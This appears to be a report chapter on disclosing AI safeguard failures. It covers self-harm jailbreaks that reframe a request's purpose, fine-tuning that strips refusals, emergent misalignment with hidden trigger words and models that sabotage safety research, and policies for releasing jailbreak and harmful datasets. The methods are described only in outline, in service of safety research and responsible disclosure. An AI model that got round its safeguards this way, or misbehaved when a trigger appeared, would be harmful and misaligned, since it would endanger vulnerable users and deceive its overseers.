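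Schoene took this to Cansu Canca, an ethicist at the same university, and they tested six chatbots with two scripted conversations, one about self-harm and one about suicide (Schoene and Canca, 2025, *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*). In each conversation, the user stated a harmful intention and then changed the apparent purpose of the questions. Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and the paid version of ChatGPT failed the self-harm test, and Perplexity and the paid version of ChatGPT also failed the suicide test. The free version of ChatGPT and a chatbot called Pi passed both. A practising doctor checked the answers and confirmed that some of the information could lead to lethal harm.

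Schoene and Canca's results are less exact than those of the health disinformation studies. They give one outcome per chatbot and script, without the number of attempts, and acknowledge that they set no firm threshold for failure. They count Claude as failing on self-harm, although they write that it listed no explicit tools or methods. They write in their introduction that five of the six chatbots failed at least one test, but their results table shows four. An engineer who received these findings would have needed the full transcripts to know what to reproduce.

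Before publishing, the pair reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic. Their paper records only that the companies acknowledged receipt. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* (2025) adds that the acknowledgements were automated and came after several attempts, and that no company had followed up. The response was no better than the one Barton-Cooper got from xAI that October.

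The researchers left the prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper but printed outlines of both conversations. They offered full transcripts to other researchers who had ethics board approval, and hoped to publish everything once the companies had fixed the problem. Because the companies didn't reply, the researchers could only learn of a fix by rerunning the tests.

The companies may have changed their models without replying to the researchers. Two days after the university said they had not replied, the Los Angeles Times reported that they had altered the models to stop discussing self-harm when given the researchers' prompts. But the newspaper gave no dates or numbers for any retest, and a version of the paper dated 10 September described the problems as still being resolved. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working with mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses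 to vulnerable users.

Schoene and Canca's next study gives better evidence of improvement. About a year after the first, they tested eight chatbots on 16 conditions over hundreds of conversations. Most of the models now withstood repeated attempts to get round their safeguards on suicide and self-harm, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* also notes recent improvement on explicit suicide and self-harm content. The company Mpathic found that six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the signs of risk were subtle, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

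The 2025 report was not the only reason for this. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him towards suicide, and more lawsuits followed. OpenAI called his death tragic but denied responsibility. According to Axios, lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny are pushing the companies to prove their chatbots are safe. The lawsuits would probably have led to new safeguards even if Schoene had never written to anyone.

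The improvement was also narrow. The newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek had failure rates of 81% on sensitive mental health questions, and chatbots gave detailed answers about illicit drugs and about avoiding food. Hiding the user's intention made failure more likely across all the models. The companies seem to have strengthened safeguards on the topics that had drawn the most attention. If they had treated the 2025 finding as a general weakness, that safeguards fail when a request's apparent purpose changes, the repair should have helped with eating disorders too.

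The companies may consider some of those failures acceptable answers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have stated policies on suicide and self-harm, but these do not explicitly cover many of the other conditions. In one test the researchers posed as a novelist who needed information about postpartum depression, and real novelists do ask such questions. The researchers contacted the companies repeatedly and received no response, and the university's news office heard nothing before it published. Without an answer, a researcher who finds the same behaviour again will not know whether to report it as a flaw or argue for a change in policy.

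## Alignment and fine-tuning studies that found safeguards could be trained away

Some researchers have found that training a model further can weaken its safeguards. A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak can at least block the prompt, even if the weakness behind it remains. When further training has weakened the safeguards, there is no prompt to block, and that training may be something customers do every day for ordinary purposes.

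Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. A business that wants a model to answer in its house style collects requests, writes the answers it wants, and trains the model until such answers become more likely. This training changes the model's parameters, which also affect how readily it refuses requests, so its refusals can change too.

People can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines. Developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model and lets the customer use it without handing over the parameters. The developer can therefore inspect the examples before training and test the copy afterwards.

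### Refusals weakened by harmless data

OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. Within about two months, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had tested how fine-tuning affected the model's refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They also fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only answers that scored 5 counted as harmful.

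Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training it on Alpaca, a popular public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, also raised the share, from 5.5% to 31.8%. A second harmless dataset had a similar effect, and Llama 2's share rose from under 1% to between 12% and 16% after training on the same two datasets.

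Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its refusal training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Either could happen even if the fine-tuning data contains no harmful examples.

This team was testing security, so it did not make its discovery by accident. But its results imply that customers could bypass safeguards accidentally and never find out. In the researchers' example, a company fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high school students and assumes the original safeguards will survive. The company would have little reason to ask its chatbot for malware, one of the subjects on which harmless training weakened the safeguards most.

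The team told OpenAI before publishing and discussed with the company how to make fine-tuning safer. The researchers had research credits from OpenAI and evidently had better access to the company than the health researchers who reported through its website that autumn. But the team wrote only that some mitigations "may be deployed" as a result and named none, so readers could not tell whether the report had changed anything. The team also accepted that any change might stop others from reproducing its results.

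The team's tests suggest why a complete repair was unlikely. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data cut the share of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23% for a model trained on harmful examples, but only from 31.8% to about 20% for the one trained on Alpaca. A small set of innocent-looking examples that the team had designed to remove refusals passed every filter it tried on uploaded data. Testing after fine-tuning could miss a model trained to misbehave only when a secret phrase appeared.

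The researchers withheld their harmful requests and the models' answers, partly because some answers contained possibly real links to malicious websites. To let others check the work, they also reported results on a public set of less realistic requests. They planned to release their code without the harmful data, arguing that ordinary fine-tuning already did damage. Withholding the answers made sense, but they also printed the innocent-looking examples in full. That is harder to defend, because OpenAI could block those exact examples but not every variation on them.

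### An accident during research on self-awareness

In 2024, researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, discovered emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models could describe their own behaviour. They had trained a model to prefer risky choices and found that it described itself as risk-seeking, although its training data never mentioned risk. Next they trained a model to write insecure code, which hackers could exploit, and asked it to rate itself. It gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values.

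The second rating made the team suspicious. Jan Betley told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. The team then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and it gave some malicious answers. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Betley calls this a "totally accidental finding".

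The model passed the napalm test, which is the kind of check Barton-Cooper recommends for research tools. A team that had tested the model only with forbidden requests might well have released it believing it was safe.

The researchers posted their results in February 2025, and a later version appeared in Nature as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained unrequested, undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as recommending violence, praising Nazis or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about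 50%, and an open-weight model from Alibaba also showed the effect.

The effect largely disappeared when the training answers contained secure code, or when the user had asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as a security class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learned the apparent intention behind the answers, not just the habit of writing bad code.

Whether this is a safeguard bypass is debatable. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o not to encourage violence, and further training made it do so, which fits the definition. But the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so someone who wanted instructions for a weapon would gain little from them. Models fine-tuned to accept such requests did not produce the same broadly malicious answers.

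It is unclear whether OpenAI heard about the finding before February 2025. In their acknowledgements, Betley and colleagues thank OpenAI for computing credits and an audience at Anthropic for feedback, but they don't mention reporting the finding to either company in advance. They publicly released their training data and code.

The team did take one useful precaution against misjudging the finding. It asked people to predict the outcome of such an experiment without revealing that it already had a result, and those people did not expect what the team had found. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, describes this in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview from summer 2026. Other researchers could use the same method to learn how new a finding is without disclosing it.

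### OpenAI's response

OpenAI published *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* in June 2025, four months after the first paper. It credits Betley's team and reports that training on wrong answers in many other narrow subjects, such as car maintenance, had the same effect.

The researchers also looked for a cause inside GPT-4o. They broke the model's internal activity into patterns and found one that was most active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They then retrained the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and it gave no misaligned answers on their test. They proposed monitoring such patterns during training for early signs of misalignment.

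This response goes much further than acknowledging receipt, and because OpenAI published it, other developers could use it too. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other patterns also weaken as part of the effect, and that strengthening some of them can restore good behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. If further research confirms this, a developer might one day be able to warn a customer before training starts.

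But OpenAI announced no change to its fine-tuning service in its June post, and the 120-example repair may be less complete than it looks. Evans's team later tested several remedies, including retraining on good data. The treated models did well on the usual questions but still misbehaved when a question resembled the original bad data. In one experiment, the team mixed a few poisonous seafood recipes into a large set of normal ones. The resulting model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when the question mentioned the maritime industry. As with Gemini and the health disinformation prompts, a retest using only the original questions would have missed the problem.

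### Disclosure without a discrete fix

In mid-2026 Evans was still describing partial remedies, so researchers who had waited for a complete fix before publishing would have stayed silent for years. A fixed deadline for publishing, such as 45 or 90 days, is more practical. That is enough time for a company to start screening uploads more strictly, mixing in examples of refusals or testing each copy before the customer gets it, though not to change how neural networks learn. A report should ask for measures like these and include a test of how well they work. It shouldn't go to a bug bounty that pays only for flaws with a discrete fix.

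The finder also has to decide whom to tell, and as with CERT/CC's gradient-descent weakness, the list is open-ended. Any company that sells fine-tuning, and any customer who has used it, may have the problem. A private report to OpenAI would not have prompted the company with the school chatbot to retest it, and in practice only publication could reach such customers.

Developers may have the problem in their own models without knowing. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic trained models for internal use to answer every request so it could measure dangerous abilities, and this unintentionally made them somewhat misaligned. Anthropic researchers also reproduced emergent misalignment in a setting close to their normal training, where a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks later tried to sabotage safety research. A private report to one company about insecure code would probably not have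 led another company to look for this problem.

Disclosure can achieve even less when a model's weights are open. If Qi and colleagues had reported the Llama 2 results to Meta and waited, Meta could have improved its next model, but it could not have screened people's training data or changed the copies they had already downloaded. The researchers suggest that licences could require safety checks after fine-tuning, but they admit that enforcement would be difficult and put more hope in research on safeguards that are hard to train away. Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that nothing stops people from undoing much of a model's alignment if they can keep training it after release.

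Once an open-weight model has been released, an embargo can therefore only delay attackers from learning of the flaw. Private reporting is much more useful before release, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights. Someone who finds a general weakness and knows that a more capable open-weight model is coming has good reason to contact its developer at once.

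### The case against publishing early

Early publication can also show people how to misuse a finding. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature released with the article, a referee who recommended publication expected the work to set off research on simple data-poisoning attacks, in which someone plants harmful examples in data that others will train on. Betley and colleagues list deliberate poisoning and malicious fine-tuning among the risks. They also showed that a model's misalignment can stay hidden until a particular word appears. An attacker could use that to share an open-weight model that passes ordinary tests. Even defensive research can help attackers, since they can learn how much bad data to plant from a study that measures how much it takes to cause the effect.

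Another referee wanted the researchers to test defences as well, or explain why none was possible. They replied that defences were too large a subject for the article, and that nobody can apply one without knowing the problem exists. They also pointed out that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all published follow-up work.

This is a good argument for reporting the finding, but it doesn't show that the public had to be told first. OpenAI could have begun its study after a private report. Publication brought in far more people, including a group at Imperial College London that soon found stronger effects from training on bad medical and financial advice. But a short embargo would have delayed their work by only a few weeks or months.

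The risk from publishing seems to have been fairly low. People who want a malicious model can train one on openly malicious text, and the insecure-code version of GPT-4o behaved normally most of the time. The second referee also doubted that many practitioners would train on such data, and the researchers agreed that the effect was unlikely when people chose their examples carefully. Open publication was therefore reasonable, though notifying OpenAI in advance would have taken little effort. The company could then have started working out why its checks on training data had not flagged the team's datasets.

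Qi and colleagues had more reason to notify the model's developer, because their method cost only a few cents and made a commercial model comply with almost any harmful request.

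## Releasing harmful text and attack prompts made during research

Qi and colleagues withheld the harmful requests from their fine-tuning study, while Betley and colleagues published all their training data. Anyone who builds a harmful dataset must also decide whether to release it, even if no safeguard failed, and a release is hard to reverse once others have copied the data.

Language researchers had guidance on handling harmful text before chatbots became common. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) distinguish harmful text that a study sets out to collect from harmful text that turns up in unrelated work. They also consider whom the text could hurt, including the people it describes, the researchers who handle it and those who publish on it. They propose that authors record the risks and their precautions in a standard statement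 called HarmCheck.

Because the linguist set out to collect hateful sentences, she could plan from the start how to store and share them. Her plans probably don't cover the weapons answers, which she got by accident.

Research teams have released harmful text and attack prompts on different terms. In 2022, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues published *ToxiGen*, a set of machine-written sentences for training hate-speech detectors. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic published records of people attacking the company's models alongside *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) required people to fill in a form to access WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) encrypted the training data for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons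 Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that MLCommons, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks with companies and universities, keeps its attack prompts private.

| Release | Contents | Source of the text | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | About 274,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups | GPT-3 | Download through the data-sharing site Hugging Face; code also public |
| Anthropic's red-team data | 38,961 conversations, including the models' answers | Paid participants and Anthropic's own models | Open download under a permissive licence |
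| WildJailbreak | About 262,000 prompts with answers, some harmful and some harmless | Several language models | Users give their details and accept rules on responsible use |
| Turner and colleagues' data | Bad medical, financial and sports advice | GPT-4o | Encrypted file, with the password in the public instructions |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 264 harmful requests and versions rewritten as jailbreaks | Known attacks applied to existing requests | Attack prompts and answers only for authorised reviewers |

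### The open releases of 2022

Hate-speech detectors often relied on slurs or on the mere mention of a minority group. To correct this, the ToxiGen team generated subtle hateful sentences and harmless sentences about the same groups. Annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked to be hate speech, and training an existing detector on the data improved its results on human-written text. That improvement is direct evidence for releasing such a corpus, since other teams could improve their own detectors the same way.

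ToxiGen also records the prompt beside each generated sentence. Releasing these prompts did little harm in 2022, because the team used a version of GPT-3 that continued a user's text and had not been trained to refuse requests. The dataset is therefore a good precedent for sharing hateful sentences with people who build detectors, but a poor one for sharing prompts that overcome refusals.

Anthropic's data came from a deliberate security study. The company attacked its own models, so it had no other developer to notify. Ganguli and colleagues hoped that openness would help researchers agree on norms and technical standards for such testing. The transcripts contain the attacks and the models' answers, and Anthropic warned people not to train chatbots on them.

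Other developers did use the data. For *Llama Guard* (2023), a model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta took only the first message from each Anthropic conversation and generated new answers with their own model. They needed only the prompts to build this filter, so a release without the original answers could have served the same purpose.

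### Prompts paired with refusals

The WildJailbreak team searched real chat logs for the tactics people use against chatbots, then had language models combine those tactics into new prompts. It paired the harmful prompts with refusals so that developers can train a model to refuse them. It also included harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so the model doesn't learn to refuse anything unusual.

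Removing harmful answers from a released file keeps out text such as weapons instructions, but anyone with the file can still send the attack prompts to a model of their choice. Releasing prompts without answers works best when the prompts are plain requests that an attacker could think of anyway, such as "write a false article about sunscreen". A jailbreak prompt is usually more dangerous than any one answer, because it can produce many more.

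Researchers disagree about how open such collections should be. According to Maple and colleagues, the benchmark JailbreakBench requires submitters to release their attack prompts openly so that others can reproduce the results, while SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and numbers each version. The version number lets two teams confirm that they used the same prompts even if neither can publish them.

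### Training data behind a public password

Turner and colleagues produced the bad-advice datasets behind the stronger version of emergent misalignment. These datasets differ from a jailbreak collection because training on them is what causes the misbehaviour. Anyone who fine-tunes a suitable model on the files can reproduce it, so removing a prompt column would offer no protection.

The team encrypted the files but printed the password in the instructions for using them, so anyone who reads the instructions can open the files. A crawler that gathers training text collects only scrambled characters, unless someone programs it to follow the instructions. The encryption guards against accidentally training a model on the advice in the files.

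The files also contain canary strings, long random markers that let a developer find a document and exclude it from training data. A canary only works if the developer searches for it and it is still attached when the text is copied. Someone who pastes fifty examples into a blog post will probably leave it out. Canaries are still worth including because they take little effort to add and can also reveal whether a model was trained on the file. A model that can complete the random string was almost certainly trained on the file or a copy of it.

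### What MLCommons publishes and what it withholds

MLCommons keeps its attack strings secret because it believes publishing them would help malicious users and make the benchmark less useful as a test, according to its Q&A on the first version, released in October 2025. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) applied publicly known jailbreaks to 39 open-weight text models and reported the results without naming the models. Thirty-five of the models received lower grades under attack.

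MLCommons took 1,200 underlying harmful requests from its public demonstration set, so it was protecting only the jailbreaks added to them. Skilled attackers could find most of those jailbreaks in the literature, so withholding them mainly keeps less skilled attackers from getting a tested, ready-made collection. The benefit to the benchmark is clearer, because developers can't train their models on prompts they don't have.

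MLCommons (2026) supports this concern by citing BenchRisk, a review that scored 26 AI benchmarks on how long they would remain informative. The median score was 5 out of 100, while MLCommons' own safety benchmark, which keeps its prompts private and holds others in reserve to replace old ones, scored 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but several BenchRisk authors also worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmarks. The argument about training on public test data is sound even without the score.

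In February 2026 MLCommons published a classification of jailbreaks by how they work, and invited researchers to submit new techniques for later versions. Submitting an accidentally discovered bypass to MLCommons doesn't replace reporting it to the developer. Maple and colleagues say that developers should learn the general cause of a failure while the benchmark's prompts stay protected. That makes sense for known attacks, but a developer facing a new one needs the prompt itself, so the linguist would still have to contact all three companies.

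By June 2026 MLCommons was arguing, in a post titled *The patch model is breaking*, that AI evaluation needs a new way to disclose its findings. The fullest statement of its approach came with version 1.0 of the benchmark in October. The organisation commits itself to treating every disclosure as irreversible and to judging material by its worst realistic harm, not its typical harm. For each subject it considers:

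- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could reverse it;
- whether the content has a lawful use;
- whether attackers mainly lack information, or lack materials that no text could give them;
- how capable the people likely to act on it are.

These questions would suit both a single researcher and a large organisation. Hateful sentences have a lawful use in training detectors, and few people who want to write abuse lack the information to do it. For weapons instructions, the answers to all of the questions can weigh against release.

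Version 1.0 tested eight open-weight models with 24 requests in each of 11 subjects. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. For requests about weapons capable of mass harm, it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. MLCommons published an overall grade for each model, and results by subject and by type of attack averaged across all eight. It withheld the specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and each model's results by subject. It published its scoring rules and error rates but not the automated judge's prompts or thresholds.

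MLCommons expects never to publish weapons results in more detail than an average across models. It had planned to be equally careful about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts said that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. It now expects to publish those results once it can attach margins of error. A team without such contacts might not have considered disclosing more.

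The present data couldn't support those margins. Each model answered 24 plain requests per subject, so one changed judgement moves its rate for that subject by about four percentage points. The low 1.56% starting rate for violent crime across all eight models appears to come from three answers out of 192.

Another problem is that, among answers people had also labelled, the automated judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it had done this on the full set, the reported rate of unsafe answers under attack could hardly have been as low as 18.65%. The labelled answers may have been harder to judge than the rest, but readers can't check because MLCommons shares the responses and scoring records only with authorised reviewers. The only outside check it reports so far is a review of the attack code by one of its member organisations.

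Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps test items private, but it publishes each model's results on chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it estimated that a single attempt on chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can help an attacker choose a model, but they also give customers and regulators a reason to demand better safeguards. For hosted models, the benefit of that pressure may well outweigh the risk, since the developer can respond by changing its filters. MLCommons has a stronger case for withholding the same detail because it tested open-weight models, and nobody can repair the existing copies of those.

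### What access controls can stop

An access form does little to stop a determined attacker. If approval is automatic, as it was for WildJailbreak, a false name and an invented purpose are enough to get the data. The form does stop casual browsing and most crawlers, and it gives the dataset's owners a list of people to contact if they later find a problem, such as personal information in the text. Manual approval can do more, but somebody has to read the requests for years after the project's funding ends. It also tends to favour applicants with a university address over self-taught researchers with equally good purposes.

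Anyone who receives gated data can still pass it on, so gating keeps working only if later users respect it. The Stanford AIMS Lab does so in a database that records how models performed on h4rm3l, a gated collection of jailbreak prompts. The database stores only an identifier for each question and refers readers to the original source for the text, so other researchers can analyse the scores without the lab creating a second public copy of the prompts.

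Licences work through law and reputation, so an anonymous attacker will ignore them. A condition such as "research use only" may persuade a company's lawyers to keep a dataset out of a product, and it gives the owner grounds to demand that a website remove a copy. But most small teams can't realistically enforce a licence, because they would have to find the breach and pay for a legal dispute, possibly in another country.

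A private password has much the same strengths as a form, and it also prevents someone who steals the file without the password from reading it. After decrypting the file, though, the recipient has an ordinary copy. An owner who wants to be able to withdraw access later would do better to let approved users run their analysis on the owner's computer and take away only the results. This takes far more work to maintain, and it would be excessive for sentences like those in ToxiGen.

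Redaction is the only measure here that still works after a file has leaked, because the dangerous detail is no longer in the file. But it can remove what made the data useful. A weapons classifier trained on answers with the technical content cut out may learn to recognise headings and polite openings. A hate-speech detector needs the slurs, so the linguist could reasonably keep full sentences in the gated dataset and partly mask the examples in the paper, where readers only need to understand the categories.

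### Tiered access in biology

Biologists faced a similar problem with AI-designed proteins. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for sequences linked to toxins and dangerous viruses. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) asked whether AI could rewrite a dangerous protein so that it might keep its function but no longer resemble the original closely enough for screening to flag it.

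Researchers used public design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran the matching DNA sequences through screening software, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked privately with screening providers on improvements, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. Publishing the full list would have shown people which variants still got through.

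The article in *Science* gives the general method and results, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data. IBBIS sorts the data into tiers by risk. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and experts review the request before IBBIS grants access under an agreement. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this.

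The arrangement solves several problems that MLCommons and the jailbreak researchers still have. The original authors don't decide who may check their work. Access can continue after they change jobs, and a tier can be opened up once its contents no longer pose much risk. A referee or rival laboratory can also ask for enough detail to repeat the analysis, which isn't possible when a paper withholds its data.

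A linguist would find this arrangement hard to copy. Biosecurity has a recognised group of screening providers and a body willing to hold the data, and Microsoft could pay for an endowment. No comparable body holds jailbreaks for small research teams. A university data archive might store a corpus of hateful text and handle requests for it, but its staff would struggle to judge whether a prompt could still get past a current model's safeguards. The most practical idea to borrow is dividing the material by risk, so that one dangerous file doesn't determine the terms of access for everything else.

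### What replication and fair comparison require

Withholding harmful text and attack prompts makes research harder to check and compare. If a team reports that its monitor catches 90% of misbehaving agents, another team can't tell whether the examples were unusually easy without seeing them. If two detectors are tested on different hateful sentences, their scores may differ because of the sentences. Withholding also hurts small companies more than large ones, since a large developer can generate its own attack prompts and has millions of real conversations to learn from.

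Unlike small teams, MLCommons also has agreements with AI providers that let it send thousands of harmful test prompts without setting off their abuse detection. The linguist has no such permission, so a published corpus might save her from generating her own and risking her account. If every team keeps its data private, more people will have to repeat the same awkward prompting, and some of them will find new bypasses.

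These benefits don't all require the same release. Another team needs the sentences and their labels to repeat a detector's training. But the owner of a private test set can compare two finished detectors without releasing it, by running both on the set and publishing the scores. In 2025, MLCommons set out a policy of giving developers notice and a practice test before it includes their models, so they can prepare for the type of test without seeing the actual questions. A claim about how easily a model produces hate speech is harder to check without the prompt, but one trusted laboratory could repeat the experiment and report whether it got the same result.

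The case for withholding is strongest when the material would give an attacker something new and few defenders need it. STRIDE's generator prompt met both conditions. ToxiGen's sentences mostly didn't, and neither do false health articles, although a large, polished set could save a propagandist some work. The case is stronger for a corpus of detailed weapons answers, even if each answer combines public facts, because collecting and organising those facts is part of the work an attacker would otherwise have to do.

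### When a corpus reveals the method

Deleting the prompts from a dataset may not hide how a researcher produced it, because a spreadsheet can still hold them in a hidden column and a code repository preserves old versions of deleted files. Someone preparing a release should export the approved columns to a new file and start a new repository. This takes minutes and avoids searching the old repository for everything sensitive.

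The generated text can also reveal the bypass method. Models often repeat part of a request, explain what role they are taking or follow an unusual layout that the prompt asked for. One such answer may reveal little, but an experienced attacker who saw ten thousand answers with the same odd opening could work out what kind of prompt produced them. The linguist can remove introductions and closing remarks and keep only the sentences her detector needs. Cleaning the data also helps the research, because if the sentences still share a strange structure, the detector might learn that structure instead of hatefulness.

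The accompanying paper can also reveal a bypass, which is easy to overlook. Good documentation names the model, the date, the settings and the steps taken when the model refused. Together these details can be enough to reproduce the bypass, even if the paper never quotes the prompt. Until the developers have fixed the bypass, the researcher could name the models and dates and say that she has withheld the wording for security reasons. Other researchers can then allow for the models' likely biases and ask her for the rest.

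Fine-tuning data need a different check, because training on them may weaken a model's safeguards regardless of what the text itself reveals. Qi and colleagues found this effect even with harmless data, so the risk alone can't justify withholding a dataset. A team with the resources could fine-tune a small open-weight model on its corpus and compare how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after. A large drop in refusals would justify warning users. If the model also began offering dangerous advice unprompted, restricting access to the corpus might be justified too.

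### Content that is illegal to hold

All these arrangements assume that the researcher may lawfully possess the material. Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest exception. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child, including a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes possession an offence, though a person charged with it can argue that they had a legitimate reason. The offence of making an image has no general exception for research, so someone who prompts a model to see whether it will produce such an image may commit a serious crime if it does.

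In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test legally whether models can generate abuse imagery. The testing would be done under safeguards for handling what they find. The proposal covers only bodies that ministers choose, so a linguist or student shouldn't assume that good intentions or a university post amount to authorisation.

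Someone who comes across a child abuse image by accident should not try to reproduce it, save examples for a paper or attach them to a report. Reporting systems need to allow for this, because an upload form that demands evidence could lead a well-meaning finder to distribute illegal images. FLARE-AI, a tool described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, asks about child abuse material in its first step and directs the user to the authorities instead of accepting the material.

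The law on written material is less uniform. The image offences don't cover ordinary text, though a separate UK offence covers possession of a manual on how to abuse children sexually. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, which could include detailed weapons answers from a chatbot. The act allows a defence of reasonable excuse and, since 2019, has named academic research as an example. That should reassure a researcher who keeps a few answers securely to report a flaw, but the defence would be much weaker for someone who posted a thousand of them online. A student who finds weapons answers while working on something else has little reason to keep any once the developers have confirmed the problem.

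## What ethics boards and publication venues require

The linguist's paper is due in three weeks, and the conference's reviewers may be the first outsiders to ask how she handled the weapons answers. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so a submission rule can determine whether a developer learns of a flaw before the public does. Security conferences expect authors to report flaws, but machine-learning and language conferences, where accidental discoveries are more likely to appear, ask for much less.

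### Security conferences

USENIX, which runs one of the leading security conferences, had the strictest rule for its 2026 meeting. It expected researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it. The conference could reject a paper if its authors hadn't told the developer before submitting and gave no convincing reason for waiting. Authors also had to state whom they had told and what had happened as a result. For flaws that affect many organisations, the guidelines suggested using a coordinator such as CISA. The conference listed jailbreaks among the attacks it wanted papers on, so it would be hard to argue that the rule covered only software.

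The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) gives authors more time to report to the developer. For its 2027 meeting, it strongly recommends reporting before submission but requires it only by the rebuttal deadline, when authors' answers to reviewers are due. Authors who submit before telling the developer must explain why and describe their plan. The conference never accepts a paper on condition that the authors do something later, so reviewers can treat a missing report as a reason to reject it. The authors must then wait until a year after the original submission to resubmit.

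According to the timetable in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, rebuttals were due 81 days after submission in one round and 96 days in the other, and final versions of accepted papers were due 53 and 59 days after that. A developer told of a bypass at the rebuttal deadline, the latest time permitted, would have had about eight weeks before publication, which is longer than CERT/CC's 45 days but shorter than Project Zero's 90.

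Those eight weeks protect users only if the paper stays private, but the symposium lets authors post a preprint (a public draft) during review. If an author posts one on the day of submission, the rebuttal deadline comes about three months too late to protect users.

ACM CCS, the third big security conference, requires an ethics section only from papers that raise ethical concerns. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* gives real-world vulnerability analysis as an example, and the conference can reject such a paper without review if the section is missing. The call mentions disclosure as one way to reduce harm. It sets no disclosure deadline of its own but follows the USENIX 2026 policy on details.

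USENIX has since relaxed its requirements. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 meeting, makes the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers still assess ethics and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, but it now advises authors to consult the 2026 guidelines. This makes it less clear than a year ago whether every author must report a flaw before submitting.

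Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the compulsory ethics section surprised many authors in 2025, and that USENIX rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. They also interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior researchers who had chaired programme committees, ethics committees or subject tracks. Interviewees complained that the rules differ between conferences and change from year to year. Several feared that more regulation would produce mere compliance, such as ethics sections written by a chatbot.

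Checking usually starts when a reviewer flags a paper. At conferences with a research ethics committee, one or two members then read it and ask the authors questions. According to Hantke and colleagues, these committees can only make recommendations, and the programme chairs decide.

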